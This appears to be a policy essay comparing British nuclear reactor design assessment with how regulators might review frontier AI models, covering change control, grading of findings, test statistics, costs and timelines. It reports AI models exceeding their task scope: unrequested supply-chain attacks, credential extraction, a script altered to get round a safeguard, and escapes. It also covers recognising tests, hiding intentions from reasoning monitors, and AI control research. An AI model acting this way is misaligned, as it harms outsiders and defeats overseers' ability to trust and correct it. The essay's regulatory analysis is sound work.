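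The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified, and must follow that framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers can update their definitions as the technology changes, and outsiders can compare them. However, a company can choose a high threshold. If it later raises the threshold, it must publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's agreement.

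California requires developers to publish information, but not to wait for approval, so a wrong classification deprives the public of information but does not let a forbidden product onto the market. If California required approval, it could no longer leave the definition to developers.

### Safety cases that change with the model

In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a more continuous check called a dynamic safety case. Engineers revise an ordinary safety case only occasionally. In the proposed system, software stores the argument in a form it can check and links each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it.

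The developer also attaches safety performance indicators, an idea the researchers took from self-driving cars. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a beginner break into a company's network. The indicators might include the model's scores on hacking tasks, the number of real attacks in which investigators find the model was used, and the success of newly published prompting methods. If an indicator passes its limit, the software marks the claim as doubtful, along with every claim that depends on it. The software can use the same links to find the claims a planned change would affect.

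Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a template for a safety case about hacking. It could help most where it is obvious which parts of the argument a change affects, as with a new filter or tool. Retraining is harder because the software can only follow links that somebody has drawn, and nobody before Betley's experiment would have linked training on insecure code to a desire to enslave humanity. The safety case would look sound until an indicator changed. The method would still shorten the delay between discovering a problem and reviewing everything it affects, provided the regulator could also see the alerts.

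| Arrangement | What triggers action | Who judges the change first | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer, under agreed tests | A new application |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The provider | A new conformity assessment |
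| AI Act, general-purpose models modified by others | Generally more than a third of the original computing | The company making the change | A provider's duties, without prior approval |
| SB 53 | A "substantially modified" version | The developer, under its own published definition | A public report |
| Dynamic safety case | An indicator passes its limit, or a change affects linked evidence | Software, then the developer | A review of the affected claims |

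### A hypothetical year of changes

In this invented example, a regulator approves a business assistant in January that can read documents and draft replies but cannot send anything or spend money. The regulator and the developer agree on three routes for later changes. For the most minor changes, the developer notifies the regulator and goes ahead. For moderate changes, it repeats agreed tests, sends the results to the regulator, and goes ahead if the model passes. For the most serious changes, it must wait while the regulator reassesses the affected parts of the safety case.

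| Month | Change | Trigger | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A second filter behind the existing one | It adds a safeguard and removes nothing the case relies on | Notify |
| March | Standard instructions rewritten to shorten answers | Instructions can alter behaviour | Retest |
| May | A compressed copy of the weights | The tested file is no longer the one in service | Retest |
| July | Fine-tuning on 5,000 accounting examples | All training can have side effects elsewhere | Retest everything, and reassess if an unrelated result fails |
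| September | Permission to pay invoices | The new use falls outside the approved conditions | Reassess tools, misuse and human checks |
| November | Renewed reinforcement learning on long tasks | New abilities and tendencies may appear | Reassess the whole case |

The July change is the hardest to classify. The training run was about the size of Betley's, which is a reason to require a full reassessment, but if every small run needed one, the developer might put off useful repairs. Retesting instead is reasonable only if the tests include tool use and subjects far from accounting.

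The regulator's safety case assumes that no more than 3 per cent of expert attempts to get round the safeguards will succeed. At each retest, testers make 1,000 attempts. The plan lets the developer proceed unless the success rate has risen by more than one percentage point since the previous version.

| Version | Successful attempts in 1,000 | Rise since the last version | Rise since approval |
|---|---|---|---|
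| Approved in January | 20 | | |
| New instructions, March | 28 | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Compressed weights, May | 36 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Accounting training, July | 45 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |

Every change passes, yet the success rate has more than doubled, and in May it rose above the safety case's 3 per cent. The individual steps also look like noise. If the January and March versions were equally safe, chance would produce a gap of eight or more successes, in either direction, in about a quarter of such comparisons. It would produce a gap as large as the one between January and July less than once in 500. The regulator should therefore compare each new version with the approved one as well as with its predecessor. A limit of one percentage point on the total rise would have stopped the compressed weights in May.

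Test scores can also fail to reflect the combined effect of several changes. The developer tested February's filter on the long answers the model was then giving, but in March the answers became shorter, which left the filter less text to check. By August the weights, instructions and filters all differed from those the regulator had examined, although the developer had broken no rule. A register like a nuclear licensee's would show how much had changed, and the regulator could require a reassessment after a fixed number of changes or a fixed period, even if every test had gone well.

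A developer that wanted to avoid November's reassessment could divide the reinforcement learning into ten short runs and submit each as a small repair. ONR's inspectors would ask whether the ten belonged in one proposal. An AI regulator would need the training records to check this, because ten separate repairs and one divided training run could produce very similar test results.

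## Grading safety concerns and judging the evidence

A regulator reviewing a model, or a change to one, will almost always find something that worries it. It can't refuse approval over every doubt, because then no model would pass, but if it dismisses them all, developers will stop taking its questions seriously. ONR handles this by sorting its questions to reactor vendors into three levels.

### Queries, observations and issues

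Inspectors raise a regulatory query to request clarification or more information, and a query does not imply that anything is wrong. They raise a regulatory observation when they see a potential shortfall that the vendor must do new work to resolve. They raise a regulatory issue when they find a serious shortfall that could prevent a design acceptance confirmation. According to ONR, a query can become an observation or an issue if the vendor does not deal with it properly, but inspectors who find something serious can raise an issue immediately.

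For each observation or issue, the vendor submits a resolution plan setting out the work it will do and how long it will take. The vendor may later choose a different method if the result is acceptable. ONR publishes its observations and issues without the commercial and security-sensitive details. A vendor that disagrees with a decision can take its objection as far as the chief nuclear inspector, then ask for a formal review of how ONR reached the decision.

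Issues are rare. ONR's *UK EPR* page lists only two for that design, and ONR also recorded two for the UK ABWR. One of the ABWR's issues began as an observation that ONR raised on 20 August 2014 about the vendor's plan for its probabilistic safety analysis. ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation* (2015) records that ONR escalated it to an issue on 3 July 2015, and World Nuclear News' *UK ABWR clears last Regulatory Issue* (2017) reports that ONR closed it in 2017. The issue was about whether the vendor could produce an adequate analysis, so missing evidence can threaten a design even if nobody has found a fault in the reactor.

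Inspectors raise a regulatory issue during the assessment to warn that the design may fail. A GDA issue is a problem that remains at the end of the assessment and that ONR considers significant but solvable. ONR lists it in an interim confirmation, and the vendor or a later licensee must resolve it before safety-related construction can begin. The regulators identified 31 GDA issues for the UK EPR in 2011, according to ONR's *Last issue with UK EPR reactor confirmed as closed* (2012).

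ONR published a resolution plan, a closure letter and a closure report for these issues. It closed an issue once the vendor had submitted everything it had promised, and inspectors had reviewed it and judged the response adequate. *Closure of GDA Issue* (2012) confirms all of this for an issue that ONR had published 14 months earlier, about how the containment building would behave in conditions worse than its design allows for.

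### How the UK EPR acquired a backup without computers

One of the UK EPR's two regulatory issues concerned its control and instrumentation (the sensors, computers and networks that run the plant and shut it down in an emergency). The vendors, EDF and Areva, had copied these systems from their reactor at Flamanville in France. At the time, the nuclear inspectors still belonged to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, and a design assessment had four steps instead of three.

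The design relied on two computer platforms that had many connections between them and that the same company had originally developed. The protection system, which would shut down the reactor, was the most important system, but less important ones could send it signals that enabled or blocked some of its actions. British practice was to let information flow only outwards from such a system, so that a fault in a less reliable computer could not disable it. The control room also had no manual controls or displays of the highest safety class.

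The inspectors did not believe the reliability figures either. The vendors claimed that the protection system would fail in only one emergency in 100,000, and that its backup, the second platform, would fail in one in 10,000. If the two failed independently, both would fail in one emergency in a billion. Nuclear standards normally allowed no claim better than one in 10,000 for a single computer-based system. At Sizewell B, an older British reactor with one computerised protection system and one built from simpler hardware, the claim for the pair was only one in ten million.

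HSE discussed these concerns with the vendors at a meeting in Germany in January 2009 and by telephone in March. On 16 April it raised the regulatory issue in a letter, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009). The letter listed the regulator's principles that the vendors had not shown they met, along with draft actions for the vendors. HSE wanted a plan by 22 May and a full response by the end of August, though it would accept a conceptual solution if the vendors committed to working out the details later. It also suggested a hardware backup. The EPR under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland already had one, which implied that it was reasonably practicable in Britain.

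When the vendors recalculated the plant's risk using more credible figures for the computers, the result was close to or above the highest level the inspectors would tolerate. They therefore had to add to the design as well as lower their claims. According to HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, they proposed a backup system that used no computers, one-way communication from the protection system, and manual controls and displays of the highest class.

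In the revised design, the vendors claimed a failure rate of one in 10,000 for the protection system, one in 100 for the second platform and one in 1,000 for the new backup. Multiplied together, these figures again give one in a billion, but only for an emergency all three systems could handle, and only if the systems do not share a weakness. ONR's *Issues Arising from RI02* therefore required the vendors to justify the figures separately and in combination.

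| Date | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2009 | Informal warning | Inspectors discussed the concern with the vendors |
| 16 April 2009 | Regulatory issue | HSE asked for a plan and a redesign |
| November 2010 | Regulatory observation | HSE closed the issue and moved the unfinished actions to an observation |
| 2011 | GDA issue | Nine actions still needed work before construction |
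| By 7 December 2012 | Closed | The regulators had closed all 31 GDA issues |
| Before the reactor raises power | Assessment finding | The future licensee must complete a programme of tests |

HSE closed the regulatory issue two years before the vendors finished the work. Nuclear Engineering International reported that HSE had "downgraded its concerns", which is more accurate than "closed". Anyone reading a regulator's list of closed issues needs to check whether the work is finished or has moved to another list.

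### Why the protection system needed 50,000 tests

The tests left for the licensee were a way of checking the one-in-10,000 claim. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) explains that inspectors expected 50,000 simulated emergencies, while the vendors had at first committed to at least 5,000. The difference matters because even a poor system can pass a short series of tests by luck. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is:

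*chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ*

A system that fails once in 10,000 emergencies has a 61 per cent chance of passing 5,000 tests without a failure, so the inspectors could learn little from a clean record. The same system has only a 0.7 per cent chance of passing 50,000. The vendors eventually agreed to 50,000 tests, 46,500 of them on one of the system's four parallel divisions and the rest across all four.

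Besides statistical testing, the inspectors wanted independent checks of the finished software and evidence of how carefully the vendors had developed it. One of these checks compares the program the engineers wrote with the code the machine runs. Someone reviewing an AI model has no equivalent check for its weights, because nobody wrote a program that specifies what the weights should do.

### Grading two findings about Astra

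The grades that follow are an exercise. No regulator has graded these findings, and ONR did not write its scale for AI.

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had attempted supply-chain attacks in a simulation. Such attacks reach their victims by tampering with software they rely on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the targets as simulated maintainers, the people who look after free software that other programs depend on. Nobody had asked Astra to attack them, and they were outside the scope of its task. According to TNW, Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that guard against misuse for hacking.

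Suppose a developer sought approval for two versions of such a model, one for vetted security researchers with the filters off and one for the public with the filters on. The finding would justify a regulatory issue for the researchers' version, because the developer would have to claim in its safety case that the model stays within its assigned task, and the model often did not do so in this simulation.

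For the public version, an observation would be fairer, because the testers had removed a safeguard that the public would have. That safeguard might not help much, though, because a filter designed to catch users with harmful intentions could miss an attack that the user never requested. The regulator could ask for the same simulation with the filters on. If the attacks continued, it would raise the observation to an issue.

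The regulator should also send queries about how many runs there were, how clearly the instructions stated the limits of the task, and how often each model tried to attack and failed. The published rates count completed attacks, so they combine a model's willingness to attack with its skill. If Sol tried as often as Astra but was worse at hacking, the two models would have the same harmful tendency, and weakening Astra's hacking skills would hide that tendency without removing it.

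An earlier incident at the institute would weaken a developer's objection that a simulation endangers nobody. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's account of running a hacking challenge 122 times. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The worst was an attempt to slip harmful code into open-source software. The incident did not involve Astra, but it shows that this kind of attack is not confined to simulations.

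By contrast, OpenAI itself found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. Socket, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks, reports that another simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol, though Astra had more for searching for credentials. In the flagged cases, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages, and changed a script to get round a safeguard.

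The two sets of results can both be right because they come from different tasks, so a regulator shouldn't average them. Just as a reactor that works well in normal operation still needs to survive a broken pipe, a model that behaves well in office work still needs to stay within its limits when a hacking task lets it exceed them. OpenAI's results could support approval for office work, with hacking tasks excluded.

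The other finding came from OpenAI. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This would be a regulatory issue, because the developer considered the shortfall serious enough to prevent release. The grade could fall to an observation if the failures came from ambiguous instructions or faulty test tasks. Shelving the release would not close the issue, because a developer still has the weights and may go on using them internally, whereas a vendor that withdraws a reactor design leaves no reactor running.

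| Finding | Provisional grade | What would raise it | What would lower it | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, filters off | Issue | Already the highest grade, but attacks on real targets would justify suspending internal use | Proof that the instructions had seemed to permit the attacks | New tests on unseen tasks, and containment that holds when the model ignores its limits |
| Astra, filters on | Observation | Attacks that continue despite the filters | Filters that stop almost all attacks in the same simulation | The same result from independent testers, including attempts to evade the filters |
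| GPT-6.1 Astra | Issue | Already the highest grade, but signs that the model concealed its actions would justify tighter limits on internal use | Failures that came from faulty tests | An identified cause, a retrained model and independent tests of the new version |

The regulator could also consider granting interim approval and listing the problem as the equivalent of a GDA issue. ONR can do this for a reactor because construction has not started, so nobody is exposed to the problem while the vendor solves it. An AI regulator would have to limit interim approval to an earlier stage, such as use by a small internal team without internet access.

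ONR also requires a credible plan for resolving the concern. In the EPR case, the inspectors could point to a backup in Finland and ask for something similar. A developer whose model exceeds its limits can promise more training, but it can't say in advance how the retrained model will behave. Interim approval could therefore be suitable when a filter is missing or an alarm is unreliable, but seldom when the model has a dangerous tendency.

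### What reactor inspectors grade against

An inspector who calls something a shortfall must be able to say what it falls short of. ONR's inspectors judge shortfalls against a published set of safety assessment principles, which ONR has compared with international standards, and more detailed guides to each technical subject. The principles cover, for example, how to prevent one fault from disabling several systems. ONR gives priority to the overall balance of safety and does not treat the principles as a list of pass marks.

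For example, one principle called for the EPR's protection system to detect certain faults using two different measurements if the vendors claimed a failure rate of one in 10,000. The vendors had provided two measurements only for the more frequent faults. In response, they calculated that the plant would still meet its risk targets if they claimed only one in 1,000 for faults with a single measurement.

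The principles are based on the legal duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. The usual interpretation comes from a 1949 court case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway. An employer can leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer may therefore have to adopt a measure even when these somewhat outweigh its estimated benefit.

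Inspectors seldom need to do that calculation. Under ONR's technical guidance, a vendor can meet the duty in many areas by following established good practice. Where good practice is unclear, the vendor has to keep adding measures until the next one would be grossly disproportionate. Inspectors can also use another plant as evidence, as they did with the Finnish backup, because an operator needs a good reason not to install a safety measure that another operator can install.

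ONR also has nine groups of numerical targets, all concerning radiation. Each has an upper level, which a new plant should at least meet, and a lower level that represents a broadly acceptable risk. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, the upper level is one in 100,000 a year and the lower is one in ten million. A vendor that has met a target must still make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

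### What an AI reviewer could grade against

AI reviewers have far fewer standards to apply. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds define dangerous levels of ability, but they don't set an acceptable rate of unrequested attacks. A reviewer can see without a standard that a rate of 29.2 per cent is too high, but if the developer reduces it to 0.1 per cent, it is hard to judge whether that is low enough.

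The acceptable rate of incidents depends on how widely people use the model, because its developer may run it millions of times a day. If Socket's figure of 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks were typical of everyday work, a million tasks would produce about 630. A target for AI would therefore need to limit both the rate of incidents per run and the expected number in a given period, with each incident weighted by the harm it could do. The permitted rate would also have to fall as use grew, which would be unfamiliar to developers who are used to reporting a percentage.

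The duty to reduce risk may be easier to adopt than a numerical target, because a regulator can enforce it by comparing developers. If one company monitors its agents during every dangerous test, the regulator can ask why another doesn't. Sol's lower attack rate would be weaker evidence that Astra's rate could fall, since Sol may be less skilled. Comparisons also fail when the whole industry has the same bad habit, which is more likely in a young industry with few accidents to learn from.

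Some practices that seem good may also do harm. ONR warns vendors that blindly following a standard in one area can have unexpected consequences in another. In 2025, for example, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported penalising a model in training whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model went on cheating but often stopped revealing the intention, so its reasoning became less useful for monitoring. A rule requiring developers to penalise such reasoning could have made their models harder to supervise.

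### Checking the developer's tests

ONR sometimes does its own confirmatory analysis, whether or not it doubts the vendor's. For example, it might use different software to calculate how hot the fuel would get in an accident. If the results differ, the two sides can look for the wrong assumption, because they have calculated the same thing. ONR may also hire specialists, but it makes the final decision. HSE's contractors concluded that the vendors had not shown that the EPR's control system met many of the relevant principles and standards. HSE reviewed the contractors' work before questioning the vendors.

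Outside tests of AI models do not usually confirm the developer's results in this sense. The security company Irregular tested Astra's ability to attack current software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports substantial improvement on easy, medium and hard challenges, but no success on the hardest. This is useful evidence about Astra's skill, but it doesn't show why the British institute and OpenAI reached such different results about its willingness to exceed its limits. The institute would need to repeat OpenAI's office tasks, and OpenAI would need to repeat the institute's simulation. If they still disagreed, they could look for the cause in their instructions, software or scoring.

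A model's failure on an ability test is also weaker evidence than a success, because the testers may have used the wrong harness or stopped too early. A safety case based on inability must therefore leave a margin between the hardest task the model can do and the task that would cause serious harm.

Testing a tendency requires many more runs. To show that a model attacks outsiders less than once in 10,000 tasks, with the confidence the EPR's inspectors wanted, testers would need about 50,000 runs without an attack. They could run that many short conversations, but a hacking exercise can take many hours. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. A language model can sometimes tell that a situation is simulated, which a reactor's protection system can't do unless its engineers give it that information.

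### Models that recognise tests

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both people and models were better at recognising tests in which a model was acting as an agent, which matter most for unrequested attacks. Models have become much more capable since then, so a reviewer should not assume that their ability to recognise tests has stayed the same.

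In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model's belief that it is being tested can affect its behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen or weaken that belief, they found that the belief itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

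For now, researchers can often detect this problem because models write out their reasoning before acting. That evidence is becoming less reliable. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI concluded that under adversarial conditions the model could evade monitors that read its reasoning. Most of the evidence for this conclusion came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It nevertheless wants auditing methods that do not depend on the written reasoning.

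On ONR's scale, this would count as an observation if the safety case relied on such monitors, and as an issue if nothing else would catch the behaviour. The developer could close the observation by adding a safeguard that monitors the model's actions on files and networks, regardless of its stated reasoning.

A regulator can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real tasks and keeping them secret. It can also ask the developer to measure how often the model suspects it is being tested, and to report those runs separately. Neither method is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Monitoring after release provides the most realistic evidence, but that evidence would come too late for the most serious dangers.

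### When the danger is an adversary

ONR leaves the risk-reduction duty out of its security decisions because the actions of an intelligent adversary can't be estimated numerically. Unlike an accidental failure, sabotage of a pump might be deliberately timed for when its backup is under repair.

The difference matters for AI filters. Suppose a filter fails on one dangerous request in 1,000. That figure describes the risk fairly well for users who make such requests by accident. But an attacker who writes 10,000 different versions would almost certainly find one that works, and could then publish it so that other attackers succeed on their first attempt. A clean record in 50,000 random tests would therefore be weak evidence that the filter is safe against attackers, because they do not choose their requests at random.

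An AI regulator could define the misuse threat that developers must guard against, as the government does for nuclear sites. It might specify an attacker with a chemistry degree, six months, a modest budget and several stolen accounts, and hire people to play that attacker. The developer would have to show that these testers could not get the prohibited help within those limits. Developers already hire people to attack their safeguards, but the developers usually decide how skilled the attackers are and how long they get. A threat defined by the government would make the results comparable, though the government would have to update it as attackers got better tools.

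Numbers would still be useful for this kind of test. The regulator could compare two filters by how long skilled testers took to defeat each one, or by how many accounts the testers lost. It could not calculate the probability of an attack next year from those figures, because that depends on who decides to try.

A deceptive model is harder to classify. Its developer made it, as a vendor makes a pump, but it may behave differently when it recognises that it is being inspected. AI control researchers deal with this by assuming the model is hostile. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research asked how a developer could safely use GPT-4 to write programs if it were trying to slip hidden flaws into them. They looked for such flaws with a weaker model they trusted and limited human checking. They tested these safeguards by choosing GPT-4's attacks themselves, so the result did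 not depend on GPT-4 revealing its true intentions.

A regulator that adopted this approach would treat the model as part of the defined threat. It would assume that the model knows about the monitors, recognises tests and cooperates with its copies. The last assumption is plausible, since OpenAI's agents did cooperate in July. When assessing the Astra finding, the regulator would spend less time on whether the 29.2 per cent figure could fall to 1 per cent, and more on what the model could reach if it attacked and how quickly someone would stop it.

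The main weakness of this method is that people have to imagine the model's attacks. They can do that while they are at least as good at attacking as the model, but a more capable model might find an attack they had missed, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped through flaws nobody knew about. The method would also impose expensive precautions on many harmless models. A regulator could reserve it for models able to do serious damage if they were hostile. It would have to identify those models through ability tests, with a generous margin.

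## Who pays for the review, who can do it, and how long it takes

Paying people to attack a model's filters would be expensive, and so would running a hacking exercise 50,000 times. In a reactor design assessment, the company under review pays for the regulator's work. This kind of arrangement often creates a conflict of interest when a company hires a private auditor. Whether it corrupts a public regulator depends mostly on what the company can do if it dislikes the result.

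### The vendor's bill

Before initiation, the vendor signs an agreement that lets ONR recover all its costs from then on. A limit of liability in the agreement caps what the vendor has agreed to pay. ONR prefers a limit that covers the whole assessment, but if the two sides haven't settled the scope, the first agreement may cover only initiation, and they extend it later.

The vendor pays for the inspectors' time, the specialist contractors ONR hires, and any research ONR commissions to check the vendor's claims. When Hitachi-GE signed up for the assessment of its UK ABWR, ONR said the company would pay "all costs for assessing the design", according to Nuclear Engineering International. ONR's *How we charge for nuclear regulation* says ONR makes no profit on its charges to industry, though the charges also cover staff training, work with foreign regulators and advice to ministers.

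In reply to a freedom of information request, ONR (2022) released its costs for the four designs that had received a full confirmation.

| Design | Main assessment | Resolving leftover issues | ONR's total | Start and finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | £23.5 million | £7.5 million | £31.0 million | 2007 to December 2012 |
| AP1000 | £23.0 million | £11.5 million | £34.5 million | 2007 to March 2017 |
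| UK ABWR | £34.0 million | None | £34.0 million | 2013 to December 2017 |
| UK HPR1000 | £41.9 million | None | £41.9 million | January 2017 to February 2022 |

The vendors of the two oldest designs reached the end of the main assessment with significant problems still to solve. Dealing with those problems accounted for about a quarter of ONR's costs for the UK EPR and a third for the AP1000.

These totals exclude the environmental regulators' costs and the vendor's own costs, which ONR expects to be significantly higher than its charges. Rolls-Royce SMR received £210 million of public money, partly to speed its design through the assessment, and added £280 million of private capital, according to NS Energy's *UK SMR Competition*. Most of that presumably went on designing the reactor, but ONR's largest bill to date is still less than a tenth of the £490 million total. The public money also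 indirectly helped the vendor pay the state's own regulator.

Outsiders can't easily follow these payments while an assessment is under way. ONR said in *GDA and licensing* (2025) that the 2022 figures were still its latest for completed assessments. It also said that it would probably not disclose how much a named vendor had paid for early advice, because the amount was commercially sensitive.

### Whether payment buys leniency

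A vendor has much less power over ONR than a company has over an auditor it hires. It can't take its reactor to a more agreeable British regulator, and it must pay for the review even if ONR rejects the design. ONR chooses what to sample and publishes its conclusions, including unfavourable ones. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had none of these protections before the experiment there.

American banking shows the danger of letting companies choose between public regulators funded by fees. The Office of Thrift Supervision drew most of its income from the savings institutions it supervised, and a bank could change supervisor by changing its type of charter. Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, moved to the office in 2007. Within two years, Countrywide had been forced to sell itself, and IndyMac and Washington Mutual, which the office also supervised, had failed. Congress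 voted to abolish the office in 2010. Banks under other supervisors failed too, so fees were at most part of the cause.

Drug companies have paid the FDA for reviews since 1992 and can't choose another American regulator. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fee for a new drug with clinical data was about $4.3 million. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and promised to meet deadlines in return. The economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues reported in 2005 that approvals had become faster without a significant rise in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

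In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA review deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later or to need serious new warnings. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2012 study.

This suggests that rushed decisions are a bigger danger than reviewers favoring companies because they pay the fees. But the fees and deadlines are negotiated together. Every five years the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the fees will pay for, and companies want faster reviews. AI developers that paid for their own reviews would surely ask for deadlines too.

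The nuclear evidence is thinner because neither of the following cases separates the effect of fees from other pressures. British inspectors made the UK EPR's vendors add a backup system while the vendors were paying for the assessment. The American nuclear regulator, which recovers most of its budget through fees, let the Davis-Besse plant keep running with a damaged reactor lid. A regulator can also fail without charging the company. The Federal Aviation Administration did not charge Boeing for certifying the 737 MAX, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. If fees had paid for more government engineers, the agency might have depended less on Boeing.

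Relying on fees would be riskier for an AI regulator than for ONR, because there are few frontier developers. If six companies paid equal shares, losing one would cost the regulator a sixth of its income. If the assessment were also voluntary, a developer could withdraw its model and stop paying.

An annual levy on all frontier developers, payable whether or not they submitted a model that year, would avoid most of this problem. The European Union already charges very large online platforms up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide annual net income to fund their supervision. The industry could still lobby for a smaller levy, but no single decision about a model would affect the regulator's income. The regulator should also publish what each company pays, which would be easier under a levy than under ONR's commercial agreements.

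### What an AI regulator would need

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has remained much smaller. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that became the center. Both bodies can choose which models and dangers to study, but a regulator that had to decide on every frontier model couldn't skip one when the specialists it needed, such as biologists, were busy.

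ONR's bills give a rough idea of the effort involved. If one specialist costs £200,000 a year including overheads, £41.9 million pays for about 210 years of work, or roughly 40 people throughout the UK HPR1000's five-year assessment. An AI review would probably cover fewer subjects. Suppose it takes 20 specialists ten weeks, and that developers submit 12 new models a year. The average workload is then:

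*reviews in progress = reviews started each year × length of one review in years*

If each review took ten weeks, about 2.3 would be in progress at a time, occupying 46 specialists. If each took two years and kept its whole team throughout, 24 would be in progress, occupying 480. A slow process would therefore cost both the regulator and the developers far more.

Releases also come in clusters. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both came out in September 2026. The regulator would need spare teams for such months, so the estimate below allows for four reviews at once. All the figures in the estimate are assumptions.

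| Need | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | Four teams of 20 | £16 million |
| Resident examiners | Ten at each of six developers | £12 million |
| Retesting changes and developing new tests | 40 people | £8 million |
| Computing for one statistical test per model | 50,000 runs for each of 12 models, at $100 a run | About £45 million |

That comes to 180 specialists and about £81 million a year, or nearly £7 million for each model. The annual cost is somewhat more than the British institute's 2025 budget. The computing figure is the least certain, because a short conversation costs far less than $100, while a long hacking exercise with many agents could cost much more, and the estimate includes only one such exercise per model. Developers could reduce the bill by supplying the machines at cost.

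Qualified reviewers may be harder to find than the money to pay them. Developers can pay specialists several times a government salary, and a regulator needs people good enough to notice what the developer's own testers missed. Like ONR, an AI regulator could hire outside specialists, for example from METR or Irregular, but it would have to check whether they also worked for the developer under review. The regulator should choose and instruct these contractors itself, even if the developer ultimately pays for them.

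The regulator would also need better access than the institutes get by invitation. Its testers would need the model's written reasoning, its training records, a version without safeguards and a reference copy they could trust. ONR requires vendors to arrange access to commercial secrets during initiation, including other companies' secrets. It also warns that late export licences can delay an assessment. A developer whose model, contractors and reviewers are in different countries could face similar delays.

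### What the two-year target leaves out

The 2024 guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) allows four years for design assessment, including 12 months for initiation. The reform of May 2026 set a target of two years. ONR excludes initiation from this target because the length of that stage depends partly on how ready the vendor is. The target therefore shortens the rest of the assessment by a third, from 36 months to 24.

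The vendor also has to wait before initiation. The UK government's *Entry to Generic Design Assessment for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2022), revised in April 2026, recommends allowing three months between giving notice and applying. A decision is expected three to four months after the application.

| Stage | 2024 guidance | Under the 2026 target |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and the government's decision | 6 to 7 months | 6 to 7 months |
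| Initiation | 12 months | 12 months, if it takes as long as before |
| Fundamental and detailed assessment | 36 months | 24 months |
| Total | 54 to 55 months | 42 to 43 months |

X-energy, the first vendor to enter after the reform, expects a similar timeline. It said in September that the assessment of its Xe-100 should take about three years, and it hopes to reuse documents that American regulators have reviewed (X-energy, 2026).

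The stricter entry requirements may also move some work to before the two years begin. A vendor that used to finish its documents during the assessment might now spend six months finishing them first. That could still save time overall, because inspectors would not have to read drafts that the vendor was about to replace. But the total time may fall by less than the official assessment time does.

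The two-year target comes from an agreement that British and American regulators signed in September 2025, according to ONR's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026). The United States now expects its regulator to approve designs in 18 months or less, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Redesigning nuclear regulation* (2026). Both countries' regulators will work under the kind of deadline that Carpenter studied at the FDA. But the British regulators say that big design changes and late or poor documents will lengthen the assessment, which should reduce the temptation to approve a doubtful design just before the deadline.

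### Which delays come from the vendor

Three small reactor designs have recently been through fundamental assessment. It took 12 months for the BWRX-300, 16 for the Rolls-Royce SMR and about 20 for Holtec's SMR-300. The BWRX-300 benefited from complete documents and parallel foreign reviews. Holtec had nearly doubled its reactor's output, from 160 to 300 megawatts, shortly before the assessment began, and ONR was the first regulator to reach a formal judgement on the design. The Rolls-Royce design was also new to regulators. These times fit ONR's view that preparation saves time, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of good documents from that of a familiar design.

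Vendors also keep changing their designs. ONR records that EDF and Areva proposed 82 changes to the UK EPR during its assessment and before site licensing, some because of experience on other EPR projects. By the end of the last main step, ONR had agreed to include 28 of them.

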